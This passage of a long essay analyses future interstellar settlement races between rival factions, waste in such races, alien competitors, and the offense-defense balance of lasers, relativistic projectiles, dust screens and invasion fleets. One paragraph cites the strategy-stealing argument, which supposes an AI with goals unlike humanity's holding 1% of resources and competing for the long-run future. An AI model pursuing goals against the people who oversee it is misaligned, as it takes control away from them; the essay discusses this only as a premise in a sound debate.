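where ρ is the density of resources and v the speed of the local expansion. Its long-distance probes then have a Lorentz factor of 1 + R₂(t)/Nm. The following table reconstructs the race from these formulas, for illustration. Rounding puts the best arrival time at almost 215 years.

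| Years spent gathering | Resources gathered (solar systems) | Speed of the final launch | Total time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uses its original 20%) | – | 0.55c | 362 years |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.67c | 302 years |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.86c | 239 years |
| 12.5 | 5.5 | 0.988c | 215 years |
| 20 | 23 | 0.999c | 220 years |
| 40 | 181 | almost c | 240 years |

Group 2 wins if it gathers for 7 to 40 years before launching. About 12 years of gathering lets it travel at close to the speed of light, and gathering for longer only delays the launch.

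The example's assumptions favor the strategy. It spreads resources evenly through space, whereas a craft travelling at 0.55c needs more than seven years to reach even the nearest star. It also assumes that Group 2 can use resources as soon as it reaches them. Sandberg acknowledges that a long development time would defeat the plan, and cites his earlier estimate with Armstrong of about 40 years. Group 2 wins by only 26 years in the example, so a 40-year delay would make it lose. In a race over thousands or millions of light years, the same delay would hardly matter.

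Group 1 also makes what Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake. It could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars, claimed them, and launched from there with more resources than Group 2. Once both sides understand this, they race for the closest stars instead of distant ones. The richer faction starts that race ahead but has the least time to react to surprises.

### How much of the prize the race consumes

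Sandberg thinks the race probably wouldn't use up the shared resources, even if each faction has reason to seize them and use them for speed, partly because long voyages leave few generations for frontier selection to act on. A faction that stops to refuel also needs few stops. The expansion of space limits a probe launched once at 0.5c to about 4 billion light years. Stopping every billion years to accelerate again extends that range by 86%, almost as much as continuous acceleration would.

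His other reason is that the radius a faction has to harvest grows only with the cube root of the Lorentz factor it wants. He takes an extreme value of 100 million, at which even the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang becomes an obstacle. The solar system alone could supply enough for a Lorentz factor of 2. Reaching 100 million would take 100 million times the resources, but a radius only 464 times as large. If a Lorentz factor of 2 takes one whole solar system, the extreme value takes 100 million of them. That is about 1% of the 10 billion stars he counts in our galaxy, or one part in 100 trillion of the 10²² stars he counts in the reachable universe. The comparison is illustrative; dust and radiation would stop the probes long before they reached such speeds.

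*Relativistic Colonization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the opposite conclusion by changing the design of the probe. It objects that Armstrong and Sandberg's probes spend most of their journey doing nothing, and proposes a probe that would collect matter on the way, copy itself without stopping and improve its own technology. This probe would reach every part of a galaxy at about the same time, whereas a probe that lands at one star has to spread outward from there, which can take tens of thousands of years. The active probe could therefore leave 10,000 years later and still take most of the galaxy. But to use the matter in its path, it must bring some of it up to its own speed by throwing the rest backwards. Faster probes have to throw away more matter, and the essay predicts that the leading probes would waste a large part of everything within reach.

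Commenters on the essay replied that accelerating all that matter would slow the probe down, and that going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes far too much energy for what it gains. The first objection is serious, because nobody has shown that such a probe could gain more energy from the matter than it uses to collect it. The second is weaker. The extra speed takes 3.5 times the energy, but it shortens a trip of a billion light years by 0.9%, or nine million years, which is more than enough to win a race (these figures are illustrative).

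In any case, speed may be the wrong place to look for waste. Sandberg himself points out that factions could use up any amount of resources by sending more probes, and that this becomes rational once they are gambling at the speed limit. An online debate in 2026 concentrated on this possibility. One side held that a tiny fraction of a faction's resources would pay for an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so spending more would achieve nothing. The other side replied that a faction could still gain by sending more settlers and escorts, and offered a simple model. Two factions each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If they spend a and b, the first faction's payoff is

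(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

The first term is what the faction keeps at home, and the second is its share of the new galaxy. The faction should increase its spending until one more unit spent wins only one more unit of territory, which happens when b/(a + b)² = 1. If both factions reason this way, a = b = 0.25. Each uses up half of what it had, and they split the new galaxy evenly, which they could have done without spending anything.

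The model's formula for dividing the prize is the same as for a lottery, so it suits a race at the speed limit. The waste grows with the number of competitors. By the same reasoning, n equal factions together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value, or 90% if there are ten, provided they start with that much.

That last condition greatly limits the damage in the early stages. Factions that own one solar system between them can burn at most that solar system, even if the prize is a galaxy. If they burned all of it, they would lose one part in 10 billion of what they won (this extension of the model is illustrative too), though anyone living there could lose everything. The waste is large only when the prize is about as big as what the competitors already hold, as when two factions that have filled one galaxy fight over the next. Many short hops would repeat that loss many times, while one or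 two very long hops would avoid most of these stages. So the disagreement again depends largely on how far a probe can travel in one voyage.

One participant in the debate once thought Hanson was probably right, but after studying the question lowered the probability that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources to about 30%. The participant said that a contest in numbers of spacecraft might still have that result, and that neither side had a strong argument yet. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, since Sandberg's calculations show that factions can travel fast without using many resources but leave open whether they would keep using more after reaching those speeds.

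Sandberg also warns against treating settlement as harmless. Factions that are far apart cannot enforce agreements, so a race that starts with bad rules, or none, could still cause major waste. Using resources too early could also be wasteful, because the universe is cooling and a given amount of energy can support much more computation in colder surroundings. He estimates that this could reduce what the resources achieve by a factor of 10³⁰. If so, a war that forced everyone to use up their reserves now would be a catastrophe even if it destroyed very little territory.

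### Patient settlers and pure expanders

In a thought experiment from 2012, two neighbouring civilisations start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. Their rivals, the Locusts, want only to expand. The conclusion, which relies on five premises, is that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, even though the Locusts devote no resources to happiness.

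The Eudaimonians can expand as fast as the Locusts if they wait to build the societies they value until they have reached the most distant accessible galaxies. In Hanson's terms, they behave like frontier colonists for as long as there is a frontier. His defenders can answer that this takes extraordinary self-control, since every colony must save its resources for as long as they could help someone further out. It is easier to program that self-control into machines than to find it in a population of settlers, but someone has to program it before the machines depart.

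**A civilisation's goals add almost nothing to the mass of its probes.** Any self-replicating probe has to carry a huge store of astronomical and technical data. Instructions about what to do after the race might add one part in a billion to that store, and since data is only a small part of the probe's mass, they might slow it by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Random delays would make far more difference than that. However, this estimate covers only instructions. A civilisation that insisted on sending living people, or on letting its colonies enjoy themselves along the way, might lose, say, 1% of its speed, which would leave it 100 million light years behind over the same distance.

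**The race is finite.** Over an unlimited distance, even the smallest handicap would eventually let the faster civilisation surround the slower one. The accelerating expansion of space limits the race to some billions of light years, which is too short for a handicap of one in a trillion to matter. This premise would fail if the acceleration ended.

**Machines can copy their goals accurately.** If they couldn't, some Eudaimonian colonies would mutate into Locusts on the way. Error correction makes such mutations unlikely, although a single lineage that mutated might have an advantage over the rest.

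**Burning resources for speed loses its purpose near the end of the race.** Early on, it may be worth burning a whole star system to speed up the settlement front slightly, because so many future colonies would benefit. That reason disappears once few unclaimed galaxies remain. The Eudaimonians would keep the last systems they settled intact, and could stop wasting resources well before then.

The fifth premise is partly in line with Hanson's argument, because the Eudaimonians also have to burn resources as long as doing so wins territory. They would probably keep about half of the territory under this argument, but it doesn't establish how much of the resources there would be left. The argument also depends on the assumption that they could defend their systems with few resources against neighbours who care only about taking those systems.

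The thought experiment is a special case of an idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. The post starts from a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an AI with different goals controls 1%. Humans could expect to keep 99% of the long-run future if, for every strategy available to the AI, humans with similar resources had an equivalent one. Jessica Taylor had proved a result of this kind for games in which the total to be divided is fixed, by imagining the humans as 99 groups, each as capable as the AI.

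A race that consumes its prize doesn't have a fixed total payoff, and the 2026 debate began with a short game showing what can go wrong in such a race. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A gets 3 points if A wins, 2 if B wins and nothing if both lose. B gets 3 points for winning and nothing otherwise. A moves first and can press a button, surrender or pass the button to B. Pressing it gives A a 60% chance of winning and leaves a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same options, with a 60% chance of winning by pressing the button. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

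B would press the button, because 60% of 3 points is 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 60% of 2 points, or 1.2, to A. Pressing the button is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. A loses only because it has more to lose than B if both of them fail. A faction that cares what happens to the stars could be in the same position against one that doesn't, and it couldn't become as reckless as its rival without giving up what it cares about.

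Others in the debate thought factions would negotiate, since almost everyone would prefer not to waste the resources they were racing to claim. That is plausible for factions that want to use the resources. Factions that value only expansion would gain nothing they care about from a slower race, so negotiation depends on these factions being few or weak.

### Rivals of separate origin

Fear of aliens could also make a faction hurry. Sandberg considers civilisations that appear at random with an average density λ. The typical distance between them is about λ^(−1/3), and half of them have a neighbour within 0.55 times that distance. If there were on average one civilisation per cube a billion light years on each side, half would have a neighbour within about 550 million light years.

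Sandberg argues that a civilisation worried about aliens should aim for distances of around λ^(−1/3). Closer galaxies are relatively few and will probably still be free later, while those much further away will probably have owners by the time anyone arrives. A rival from Earth creates the opposite incentive, because the nearest stars are then most at risk. A faction that faces both kinds of competitor has to divide its probes between near and distant targets. If it doesn't know λ, he suggests it spread its effort over all distances, with less for the more remote ones. If λ is so low that the nearest aliens are beyond the reachable universe, it can ignore them.

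The physicist S. Jay Olson modelled civilisations as bubbles that appear at random and grow until they meet. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, a very early civilisation ends up with hundreds of times as much space as one that appears today. That advantage comes from a head start of billions of years, which nobody can now choose to have, but civilisations can choose their speed. Each type's share of the universe depends on how often it appears multiplied by the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed raises that share as much as appearing eight times as often. In one scenario, expanders that travel at 0.01c are 100,000 times as common as those that travel at 0.5c, which is not quite enough to make up for being 50 times slower. For civilisations that appear late, when free space is already scarce, developing new territory quickly can matter more than a slightly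 higher speed.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* gives dates for a similar model, in which "grabby" civilisations expand at a constant speed, visibly change the space they control and prevent others from arising there. The model explains why humans seem to have appeared so early in the history of the universe, because later there would be no empty space left to appear in. The paper estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. It also estimates that they expand at more than half the speed of light, since we would probably see them if they were slower. Our descendants would meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilisation would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the upper figure is about 0.15% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord puts within reach, so on this model other civilisations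 would take nearly everything we could otherwise have had.

Even so, alien civilisations give us little reason to hurry. Suppose two civilisations expanding at the same speed will meet T years from now. If one delays its departure by a year, the border moves half a year's travel towards it. If it has such neighbours on all sides, it loses about 1.5/T of its final volume. With the model's dates, that is between one part in 130 million and one part in 1.3 billion for each year of delay (an illustrative calculation). This is at most about 40 times the loss from cosmic expansion alone. If we spent a century on safer probes or on an agreement between factions, we would lose less than a millionth of the final volume. Rivalry between factions is a stronger reason to hurry, because a faction that reached Proxima a year after a rival from Earth could lose the whole star.

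These dates assume that we could see an alien expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine civilisations might spread without producing the conspicuous signs that astronomers have looked for, so an empty-looking sky would be much weaker evidence that nobody is coming. The grabby-aliens paper accepts that if the signs were subtle, we could no longer infer from present observations how fast such civilisations expand. If the meeting came much earlier, a year's delay would lose a larger share of the final volume, but the loss would reach even 1% only if the meeting were less than 150 years away.

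Neither model describes what happens at the border between civilisations. Olson assumes that every expanding civilisation has already reached the limits of technology, so nobody arrives later with the means to retake a region. The grabby-aliens paper allows that civilisations might fight over territory or keep peaceful borders, but its estimates of how many galaxies each will hold assume that they stop expanding where they meet.

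## Defending a star system against beams and relativistic projectiles

Reaching a star first is worth little if a rival can destroy or seize what the winner builds there. A rival can attack from its own star with lasers or relativistic projectiles, which don't have to slow down on arrival as settlers do. The rival can also send machines to land and take over, but it would probably bombard the system before they arrived.

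### What "defensible" means

A system that could survive one attacker might be helpless against another with different aims. An attacker that wants to kill a planet's inhabitants only has to ruin its surface. One that wants to cripple an economy has to wreck a Dyson swarm. One that wants the star must also stop survivors from rebuilding, which is much harder. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, points out that habitats in the outer reaches of a system could escape an initial attack, and assumes that neither an attack nor a defense can be certain of complete success.

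A settlement's vulnerability also depends on its age. One space governance researcher expects new arrivals to be very vulnerable for perhaps 20 years, because they would have only spacecraft to fight with and no time to prepare anything else. They would then have a primitive Dyson swarm. After at least another century, they might start star lifting, which means removing gas from the star to use as fuel elsewhere. With enough of this fuel, they would no longer need to stay near the star.

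For two systems that both have swarms, the same researcher puts the offense-defense balance at about 1:5 in the defender's favor, and thinks 1:20 is plausible. At 1:5, a defender could hold off an attacker that used its entire swarm by diverting a fifth of its own. This is a personal guess with no calculation behind it, so the reasons matter more than the number:

- A cloud of debris around the system would absorb the start of an attack and alert the defender, who could then move collectors out of the way or put dust in front of them.
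- The defender can react at once with energy and material that are already there, while the attacker has to send everything across light years.
- An attacker 100 light years away cannot know what defenses its weapons will meet, and must wait another century after they arrive to learn whether they worked. It therefore has to use enough force to overcome anything the defender might have built.
- Repairing damage is probably cheaper than inflicting it from another star.

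In the estimate, an attack succeeds only if the attacker takes the system and keeps it. If the aim is to kill humans, the researcher thinks offense is much more likely to have the advantage, because radiation can cover a large area. Debris cannot warn a defender about a laser, since the flash from the debris travels no faster than the beam. It only delays the beam for as long as the beam takes to burn through. A defender who relied on debris and constant surveillance would also have to spend resources on both indefinitely, even if nobody ever attacked.

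### How far a beam can reach

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who says he is not a physicist, analysed the weapons in more detail. He imagined a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each controlled by a single civilisation that has reached the limits of technology. He concluded that the attacker would have to use far more mass and energy than a well-prepared defender.

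Lasers are the most alarming weapon in this analysis because they give no warning. The first light that reaches the defender is the attack. They are also easy to disguise, since a civilisation might build the same equipment to send power between its own stars. Millidge suggests that 99.9% of the power would arrive, which is somewhat optimistic. *Interstellar communication. X. The colors of optical SETI* (2018) calculates that more than 75% of the light at the laser wavelengths it considers would pass through the dust between here and Andromeda, which is still plenty for a weapon.

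Focus is a bigger problem than loss. Diffraction makes every beam spread, and the width of the spot at the target is roughly

spot width ≈ wavelength × distance / aperture

where the aperture is the width of the laser, or of the array of lasers, that emits the beam. With a wavelength of one micrometre and an aperture of 1,000 km, the spot is about 95 km wide at 10 light years. At Andromeda's distance it is about 24 million km wide, some 1,900 times the width of Earth.

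Millidge describes apertures thousands of kilometres across and targets a few hundred kilometres wide. But to focus on a 300-km target from Andromeda, the aperture would have to be about 80 million km wide, or half an astronomical unit (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun). Diffraction limits telescopes in the same way, and Millidge calculates that a telescope array would need to be about 100 AU wide to make out a one-kilometre object in Andromeda.

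An anonymous physics critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises the same objection but overstates it. It puts the required aperture at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, more than a thousand times what the formula gives. The formula's 80-million-km aperture would fit inside a Dyson swarm at Earth's distance from a star, so the correction doesn't make the weapon impossible, but it does make it much harder to build. The array would have to track the positions of its emitters to within a fraction of a micrometre while they orbited the star, and any gaps between them would scatter power away from the target.

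The critique also argues that no signal could coordinate a galaxy-wide array quickly enough during a battle. This delay would prevent sudden changes of target, but the attacker could still schedule an opening salvo tens of thousands of years ahead. The beams don't have to be in phase with each other to heat the same spot.

Millidge also underestimates how long a galaxy's combined beam would take to destroy Earth, although correcting the figure changes little. He estimates that a galaxy could concentrate 10³⁵ watts on one place and would vaporise Earth in 10 microseconds. Rob Wiblin, who retold the analysis for 80,000 Hours in 2026, said a few microseconds. Tearing Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2.2 × 10³² joules, which the beam would need about 2 milliseconds to deliver. Even if the attacker had only 1,000-km apertures and spread the same power over a spot 24 million km wide,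 enough would hit Earth to tear it apart in about two hours (an illustrative figure that assumes the planet absorbs everything that hits it).

Between neighbouring stars, an attacker doesn't need anything like a galaxy's power, or even a star's. Suppose a 1,000-km array emits one megawatt from each square metre. It uses about one part in 500 million of the Sun's output. At 10 light years, the light in its 95-km spot is nearly twice as intense as at the surface of the Sun. If the array pointed at Earth, the planet would receive four and a half times as much power as it gets from sunlight. The same beam would take nine million years to blow the planet apart, but nobody who wanted to kill its inhabitants would have to wait for that. (These figures are illustrative too.)

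### Old information and moving targets

The attacker has difficulty knowing where to point the beam. At 10 light years, the attacker sees a target by light that left it 10 years ago, and the beam takes another 10 years to get there, so the aim is 20 years out of date when the beam arrives. If a habitat changed its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, just after that light left it, it could be 630,000 km from where the attacker expects it, even ignoring the star's gravity.

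| Distance to the target | Width of the spot (1,000-km aperture) | Age of the aim on arrival | Possible error after a 1 m/s change of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years | 40 km | 8.4 years | 265,000 km |
| 10 light years | 95 km | 20 years | 630,000 km |
| 100 light years | 950 km | 200 years | 6.3 million km |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 24 million km | 5 million years | 160 billion km |

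Sandberg said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he had calculated that lasers covering a Dyson sphere could boil planets many light years away. He argued that they would be nearly useless against a spacecraft that moves about at random, because the attacker sees only where it was years ago. If the attacker widened the beam to cover the whole system, he said, the people there would just see a bright star. A simple calculation supports this last point. The Sun's entire output, spread over a disc as wide as Neptune's orbit, would deliver 6 watts per square metre, less than half a percent of the intensity of sunlight at Earth.

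A habitat that constantly changes course at random doesn't need warning of an attack, because the attacker had to choose its aim before the latest changes. A reader of that interview objected that defenders could not see a weapon travelling at or near the speed of light, so distance ought to favor the attacker. That would be right if the defender had to spot the attack before dodging.

Sandberg also describes a trade-off between information and energy: the less an attacker knows about where its target is, the more energy it has to use. For beams, the relationship is simple. If destroying a target takes F joules per square metre, and the target may have changed speed by Δv since the attacker last saw it, the energy needed to be sure of a hit is about

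E = F × π(2LΔv/c)²

where L is the distance. The energy rises with the square of the distance and with the square of the change in speed, so a habitat that moves ten times as fast costs a hundred times as much to hit. A bigger aperture doesn't help, because a narrower beam has to cover more spots.

As a rough estimate, suppose each habitat has 10 tonnes of shielding per square metre, about as much as Earth's atmosphere provides, and the attacker has to vaporise all of it. The table shows how long the attacker would need to do this from 10 light years away using the whole output of a Sun-like star.

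| Region the attacker has to burn | Time at a star's full output |
|---|---|
| Everywhere one habitat could be after a 1 m/s change | 8 minutes |
| Everywhere one habitat could be after a 10 m/s change | 13 hours |
| A disc as wide as Earth's orbit | 10 months |
| A disc as wide as Neptune's orbit | 740 years |

The figures are illustrative. They assume the attacker must burn through the whole shield, which favours the defender, and they ignore habitats that move into areas already swept, which favours the attacker. They suggest that scattering habitats near the star is not enough against a neighbour with a full swarm. The habitats would have to spread through the outer system, where sunlight is weak and they would need another source of power.

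From Andromeda, at Millidge's 10³⁵ watts, the same calculation gives a bombardment of 30 hours for a single habitat that changes its velocity by 1 m/s. A billion such habitats, far enough apart that each needed its own search, would take about 3.5 million years. Millidge's prepared civilization defends itself in this way, with billions upon billions of habitats on randomly shifting orbits, each with its own store of hydrogen for fusion. He compares attacking it to punching holes in a fog. The civilization also keeps spare factories cold and dark on obscure orbits, duplicates its sensors, and treats anything it leaves around a star as expendable.

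Millidge notes that a dense cluster of computers can support faster and more powerful minds than the same computers scattered across light years. A civilisation that relies on scattering must give up this advantage even in peacetime, because a beam would leave it no time to scatter once it saw an attack. The critique correctly adds that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat in total as concentrated ones, so they are no harder to detect, but an attacker must still predict where the habitats will be when the beam arrives. The critique has a stronger objection to Millidge's suggestion that a defender could shelter behind a black hole. The hole's gravity bends passing light inwards, so a wide beam would converge on the region behind it.

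### A swarm cannot hide

A Dyson swarm has to stay around its star, so it lacks the protection that moving habitats get. An attacker may not know where each collector is, but it knows the region they all occupy. Vaporising a kilogram of aluminium takes roughly 14 million joules. Vaporising a swarm of the lightest possible design, about 2 × 10²⁰ kg, would therefore take as much energy as a Sun-like star emits in seven seconds. A swarm as heavy as Mercury would take about three hours' worth. If shiny surfaces, dust screens and bad aim wasted 99% of the power, destroying the heavier swarm would still take only two weeks of the star's output.

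These illustrative figures assume that the attacker can turn its own swarm into efficient lasers, which nobody has shown how to do. If it can, repairing a swarm takes at least as much effort as wrecking it. Armstrong and Sandberg's simulated swarm took 31 years to build, although survivors with more factories could presumably work faster. The 1:5 estimate would then hold only for an attacker that wants to keep the star, and one that only wants to disable its neighbour's swarm would have the advantage.

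### Projectiles and how much warning they give

Unlike a beam, a projectile can correct its aim in flight. It carries its own sensors, so its data on the target improve as it approaches, and it can steer until impact. At 0.99c, a one-tonne projectile carries 20 times the energy that Korhonen cites for the world's entire nuclear stockpile.

The price is that a projectile travels more slowly than the light that reveals it. If the defender sees it at a distance L, the light took L/c to arrive and the projectile takes L/v, so the warning time is

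L(1/v − 1/c)

| Speed | Launch seen from 10 light years | First seen at 100 AU | Launch seen from Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 10 years | 14 hours | 2.5 million years |
| 0.9c | 13 months | 92 minutes | 280,000 years |
| 0.99c | 37 days | 8 minutes | 25,000 years |
| 0.999c | 3.7 days | 50 seconds | 2,500 years |

A defender firing a laser at a projectile moving at 0.99c loses half of the warning time while the beam travels out to meet it. If the defender first sees the projectile by light that left it at 100 AU, the projectile is already about 1 AU away when that light arrives. The beam reaches it half an AU from the defender, with about four minutes left before impact.

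Sensors farther out give more warning, but their messages can travel no faster than light. For one day's notice of a projectile at 0.99c, a sensor has to be 17,000 AU away, more than a quarter of a light year. To get that much notice from every direction, a defender would have to watch a sphere of that radius. A civilisation like ours would have little warning of even much slower craft. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might in theory spot a large fusion-powered probe at 0.12c from 10 to 20 AU away, which he says would give 12 to 24 hours' warning. Subtracting the light's travel time leaves 10 to 20 hours.

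Extreme speeds would leave almost no warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel so fast that a year of its journey takes less than an hour by its own clock. Its signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before it does. But it can hardly steer. With an acceleration limited to 10 m/s², about the strength of gravity on Earth, it can move less than 50,000 km sideways in that year.

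### Seeing a projectile coming

Millidge expects attackers to keep their projectiles cold and dark, send waste heat away from the target and rely on passive sensors until the last moment. Launches might go unnoticed amid a large civilization's other activity. He still thinks detection tends to favor the defender, since hardly any natural objects are as big and fast as these projectiles.

A fast projectile cannot avoid scattering the microwaves left over from the Big Bang and raising their frequency, which might make it detectable from far away. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) investigated this effect in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*. It is tiny at the speeds that matter here. They put the energy lost to drag from these microwaves at less than a few joules per second for Lorentz factors up to 10.

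The heat a projectile gains from hitting interstellar gas is a more promising source of warning. In an illustrative extension of Sandberg's calculation, a one-metre cube would settle at about 600 kelvin at a Lorentz factor of 2, and at about 1,350 kelvin at 0.99c, hot enough to glow orange. So a projectile between stars can't stay as cold as one in the much emptier space between galaxies. Its motion would also concentrate the glow forwards, towards the target. A needle-shaped projectile would stay cooler. But Millidge says sensors face more background noise inside a galaxy than around its edge.

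### Deflection

The defender only has to make a projectile miss, not absorb its energy. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* makes the same point about asteroids used as weapons, which are much slower: a defender can send an asteroid anywhere except the one place the attacker needs it to go. Millidge would use lasers around the star to burn material off a projectile's surface, which blinds its sensors, damages its engines and pushes it off course.

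According to the anonymous critique, a gentle push would not be enough. In its example, a projectile of a billion kilograms approaches at 0.9c, and the defender starts deflecting it one light-hour away. Making it miss by 100 km requires a sideways push of 25 metres per second, which the critique estimates would take about 10²⁰ joules. But the projectile carries 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, so on these figures the defender still uses about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

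The critique assumes that the defender can push the projectile for the whole 4,000 seconds it takes to cross the final light-hour, which requires tracking it from farther out. If the defender first sees it at one light-hour, 400 seconds remain before impact, and the laser reaches it with 210 seconds left. The push must then be about 19 times as strong. Even so, by the critique's measure, the attacker has spent roughly 60,000 times as much energy as the defender needs.

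Dodging is much less useful against projectiles than against beams, because a projectile may be able to steer. A habitat that accelerated at 0.01 m/s² throughout an eight-minute warning would move 1.3 km. To follow it, a projectile at 0.99c would have to accelerate sideways at 0.5 m/s², a twentieth of Earth's gravity. Sandberg says a habitat 100 metres from its expected position might escape a relativistic asteroid, but this assumes the asteroid can't steer. He acknowledges that a missile with inside information could still be a threat, and says he has not worked out what the ultimate missile would be.

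A projectile can also swerve at random, which makes it hard to hit because the defender's lasers have to cover every place it might be. Millidge thinks this eventually favors the defender, because the projectile has limited fuel and becomes easier to predict as it gets closer, while lasers around a star can keep firing.

### Decoys and saturation

The obvious way to overcome good defenses is to send more projectiles than they can handle. In Millidge's attack, each large projectile splits near the end of its flight into many small ones that weave, while decoys and electronic jamming confuse the defender. Successive waves arrive from different angles, and the first waves target sensors and lasers so that later ones meet less resistance. The projectiles leave before the beams so that both arrive together.

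At interstellar distances, this timing makes it harder for the attacker to surprise the defender. Projectiles launched at 0.99c from 10 light years away would have to leave 37 days before the beams, and a defender who saw the launch could use those days to disperse.

The number of projectiles is a more serious problem for the defender than energy. Millidge suggests that lasers around one star could engage hundreds or thousands of projectiles per second. At 1,000 per second, a defender with four minutes to shoot could stop about 250,000. In an illustrative calculation, launching that many one-kilogram projectiles at 0.99c would take less than a thousandth of a second of a Sun-like star's output, even if half the energy were wasted, so the number of launchers would limit the attacker long before energy did.

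The defender could also use its own star. If it could focus the whole output of a swarm on a column of space a million kilometres wide, the light there would be nearly eight times as intense as at the surface of the Sun, and the defender would no longer have to aim at each projectile. The projectiles' speed would help, because at 0.99c they would meet each photon head-on with 14 times its original energy. This defense requires a swarm that was designed for war and that the attacker's beams have not already damaged, so it would not be available to a young settlement, which would lack both the power and the lasers.

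### Dust screens

A dust barrier takes the defender little effort because the projectile's own motion supplies the energy of the collision. Yurtsever and Wilkinson say a 150-gram object with a Lorentz factor of 2 would have an impact energy of 36 megatons, but the formula for kinetic energy gives about 3.2 megatons.

By Sandberg's rule for when a probe breaks apart, a one-tonne projectile with a front of one square metre, travelling at 0.99c, would break up after hitting only about 0.12 milligrams of dust. A complete shell with that much dust per square metre, 100 AU from the star, would weigh about 3.4 × 10²⁰ kg, a third as much as the dwarf planet Ceres. A defender that knows which direction the attack will come from needs much less. Millidge suggests seeding dust along likely routes, where it would also light up incoming projectiles for the defender's lasers.

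But a broken projectile keeps going. If its fragments spread sideways at one kilometre per second by their own clocks, they form a cloud about 14,000 km wide by the time they have crossed 100 AU. A habitat 10 km wide would catch about one part in two million of the energy. That is still 65 kilotons, but spread over the whole face of the habitat, and thick shielding might absorb it. Earth is almost as wide as the cloud and would catch about four fifths of it. (The figures in these two paragraphs are illustrative.)

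An attacker can also adapt to a dust defence. Stopping a needle with a hundred times as much mass per square metre of cross-section takes a hundred times as much dust, and a first wave of expendable projectiles could clear a path for the rest. The dust would also endanger the defender's own ships.

### Why planets are poor places to defend

Planets are the hardest targets to defend against beams and projectiles. A planet can't dodge, and it follows the same orbit for billions of years, so an attacker can aim at it decades ahead with hardly any error. It is also large enough to catch most of the debris from a projectile that breaks up on the way. People on its surface depend on an atmosphere and climate that an attacker could ruin with a tiny fraction of the energy needed to destroy the planet.

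Millidge therefore thinks humanity should make it an immediate priority to move part of its civilisation into free-moving habitats, in case hostile aliens are nearby. Wiblin considers an attack in the next thousand years very unlikely, since none has come in the past billion years, and expects we could have backups in random orbits by then. The danger is more immediate for factions from Earth, because their rivals would know exactly where every inhabited planet is and might have come from one of them.

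### Neighbouring stars and distant galaxies

Millidge finds that defense has a strong advantage between galaxies but only a small one between neighbouring stars. The calculations above show how much of this advantage comes from distance. Moving the attacker from Andromeda to a star 10 light years away cuts both the age of its targeting data and the defender's warning time by a factor of 250,000. It also cuts the energy needed to be sure of hitting a moving habitat by a factor of about 60 billion. From 10 light years away, a telescope array less than 100,000 km wide could map the defender's system in one-kilometre detail, while an array in Andromeda would have to be about 100 AU wide.

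A recently settled system may not yet have the defender's best protection. Millidge relies on habitats that carry billions of years of fuel and don't need a star, but a new system has to build its first swarm before it can start taking gas from its star. Until then it depends on collectors that a neighbour could find and destroy with lasers.

Millidge also assumes that both sides have equal resources and technology. The critique calls this circular and argues that unequal opponents are the normal case. Commenters on Wiblin's version asked whether a civilisation with a billion-year lead might overwhelm its target with numbers. Millidge claims only that attacking takes more resources than defending when the two sides are evenly matched, so a rich enough attacker might still succeed. Factions from Earth are likely to be years or decades of growth apart, but even a few years could make a large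 difference in power early in the construction of a swarm.

Another commenter compared the analysis to early predictions about flight that treated aircraft as boats in the sky, because its weapons are all extrapolations of ships, lasers and bullets. Millidge excludes faster-than-light travel and other departures from known physics, and says the analysis can't be relied on if any of them turns out to be possible. Within known physics, the critique accepts the conclusion for wars between galaxies but rejects several of the steps behind it. It argues that poor focus hurts the attacker's lasers and telescopes more than it hurts the defender, who works at short range.

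That argument is much weaker at 10 light years, where a modest array can focus its beam tightly enough to burn anything that stays put. A prepared defender at that distance could probably save many of its people and machines, but not the swarm they depend on. The attacker would then have to reach the star and take control before the survivors rebuilt.

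## Defending against invasion and self-replicating machines

An attacker that wants the star itself must slow down before it can land anything there. Millidge considers this the basic weakness of an invasion fleet. A ship that brakes with its engines points its exhaust straight at the defenders, which it doesn't do while speeding up. A magnetic sail needs no exhaust, but its drag would give off heat in every direction. He expects a large intergalactic fleet to brake for thousands of years, during which the defenders could prepare or attack it.

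### What braking gives away

Neighbouring stars would get much less notice. If a ship brakes from speed v at a steady deceleration a, as measured on board, the first light from its burn arrives ahead of it by

(c/a) × [1 − γ(1 − v/c)]

The table gives illustrative results for a ship travelling at 0.5c.

| Deceleration | Where braking starts | Warning | Brightness when first seen (10 m/s² = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
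| 1 m/s² | 1.5 light years away | 4 years | 0.001 |
| 10 m/s² (about Earth's gravity) | 0.15 light years away | 147 days | 1 |
| 100 m/s² | 930 AU away | 15 days | 1,000 |
| 1,000 m/s² | 93 AU away | 35 hours | 1 million |

Machines can survive hard braking, so an invader could brake at the rate in the bottom row. But braking ten times as hard takes a burn that is ten times as powerful and starts at a tenth of the distance, so it looks a thousand times as bright. Even 35 hours of warning is more than twice what a defender would get from a projectile at the same speed first seen at 100 AU.

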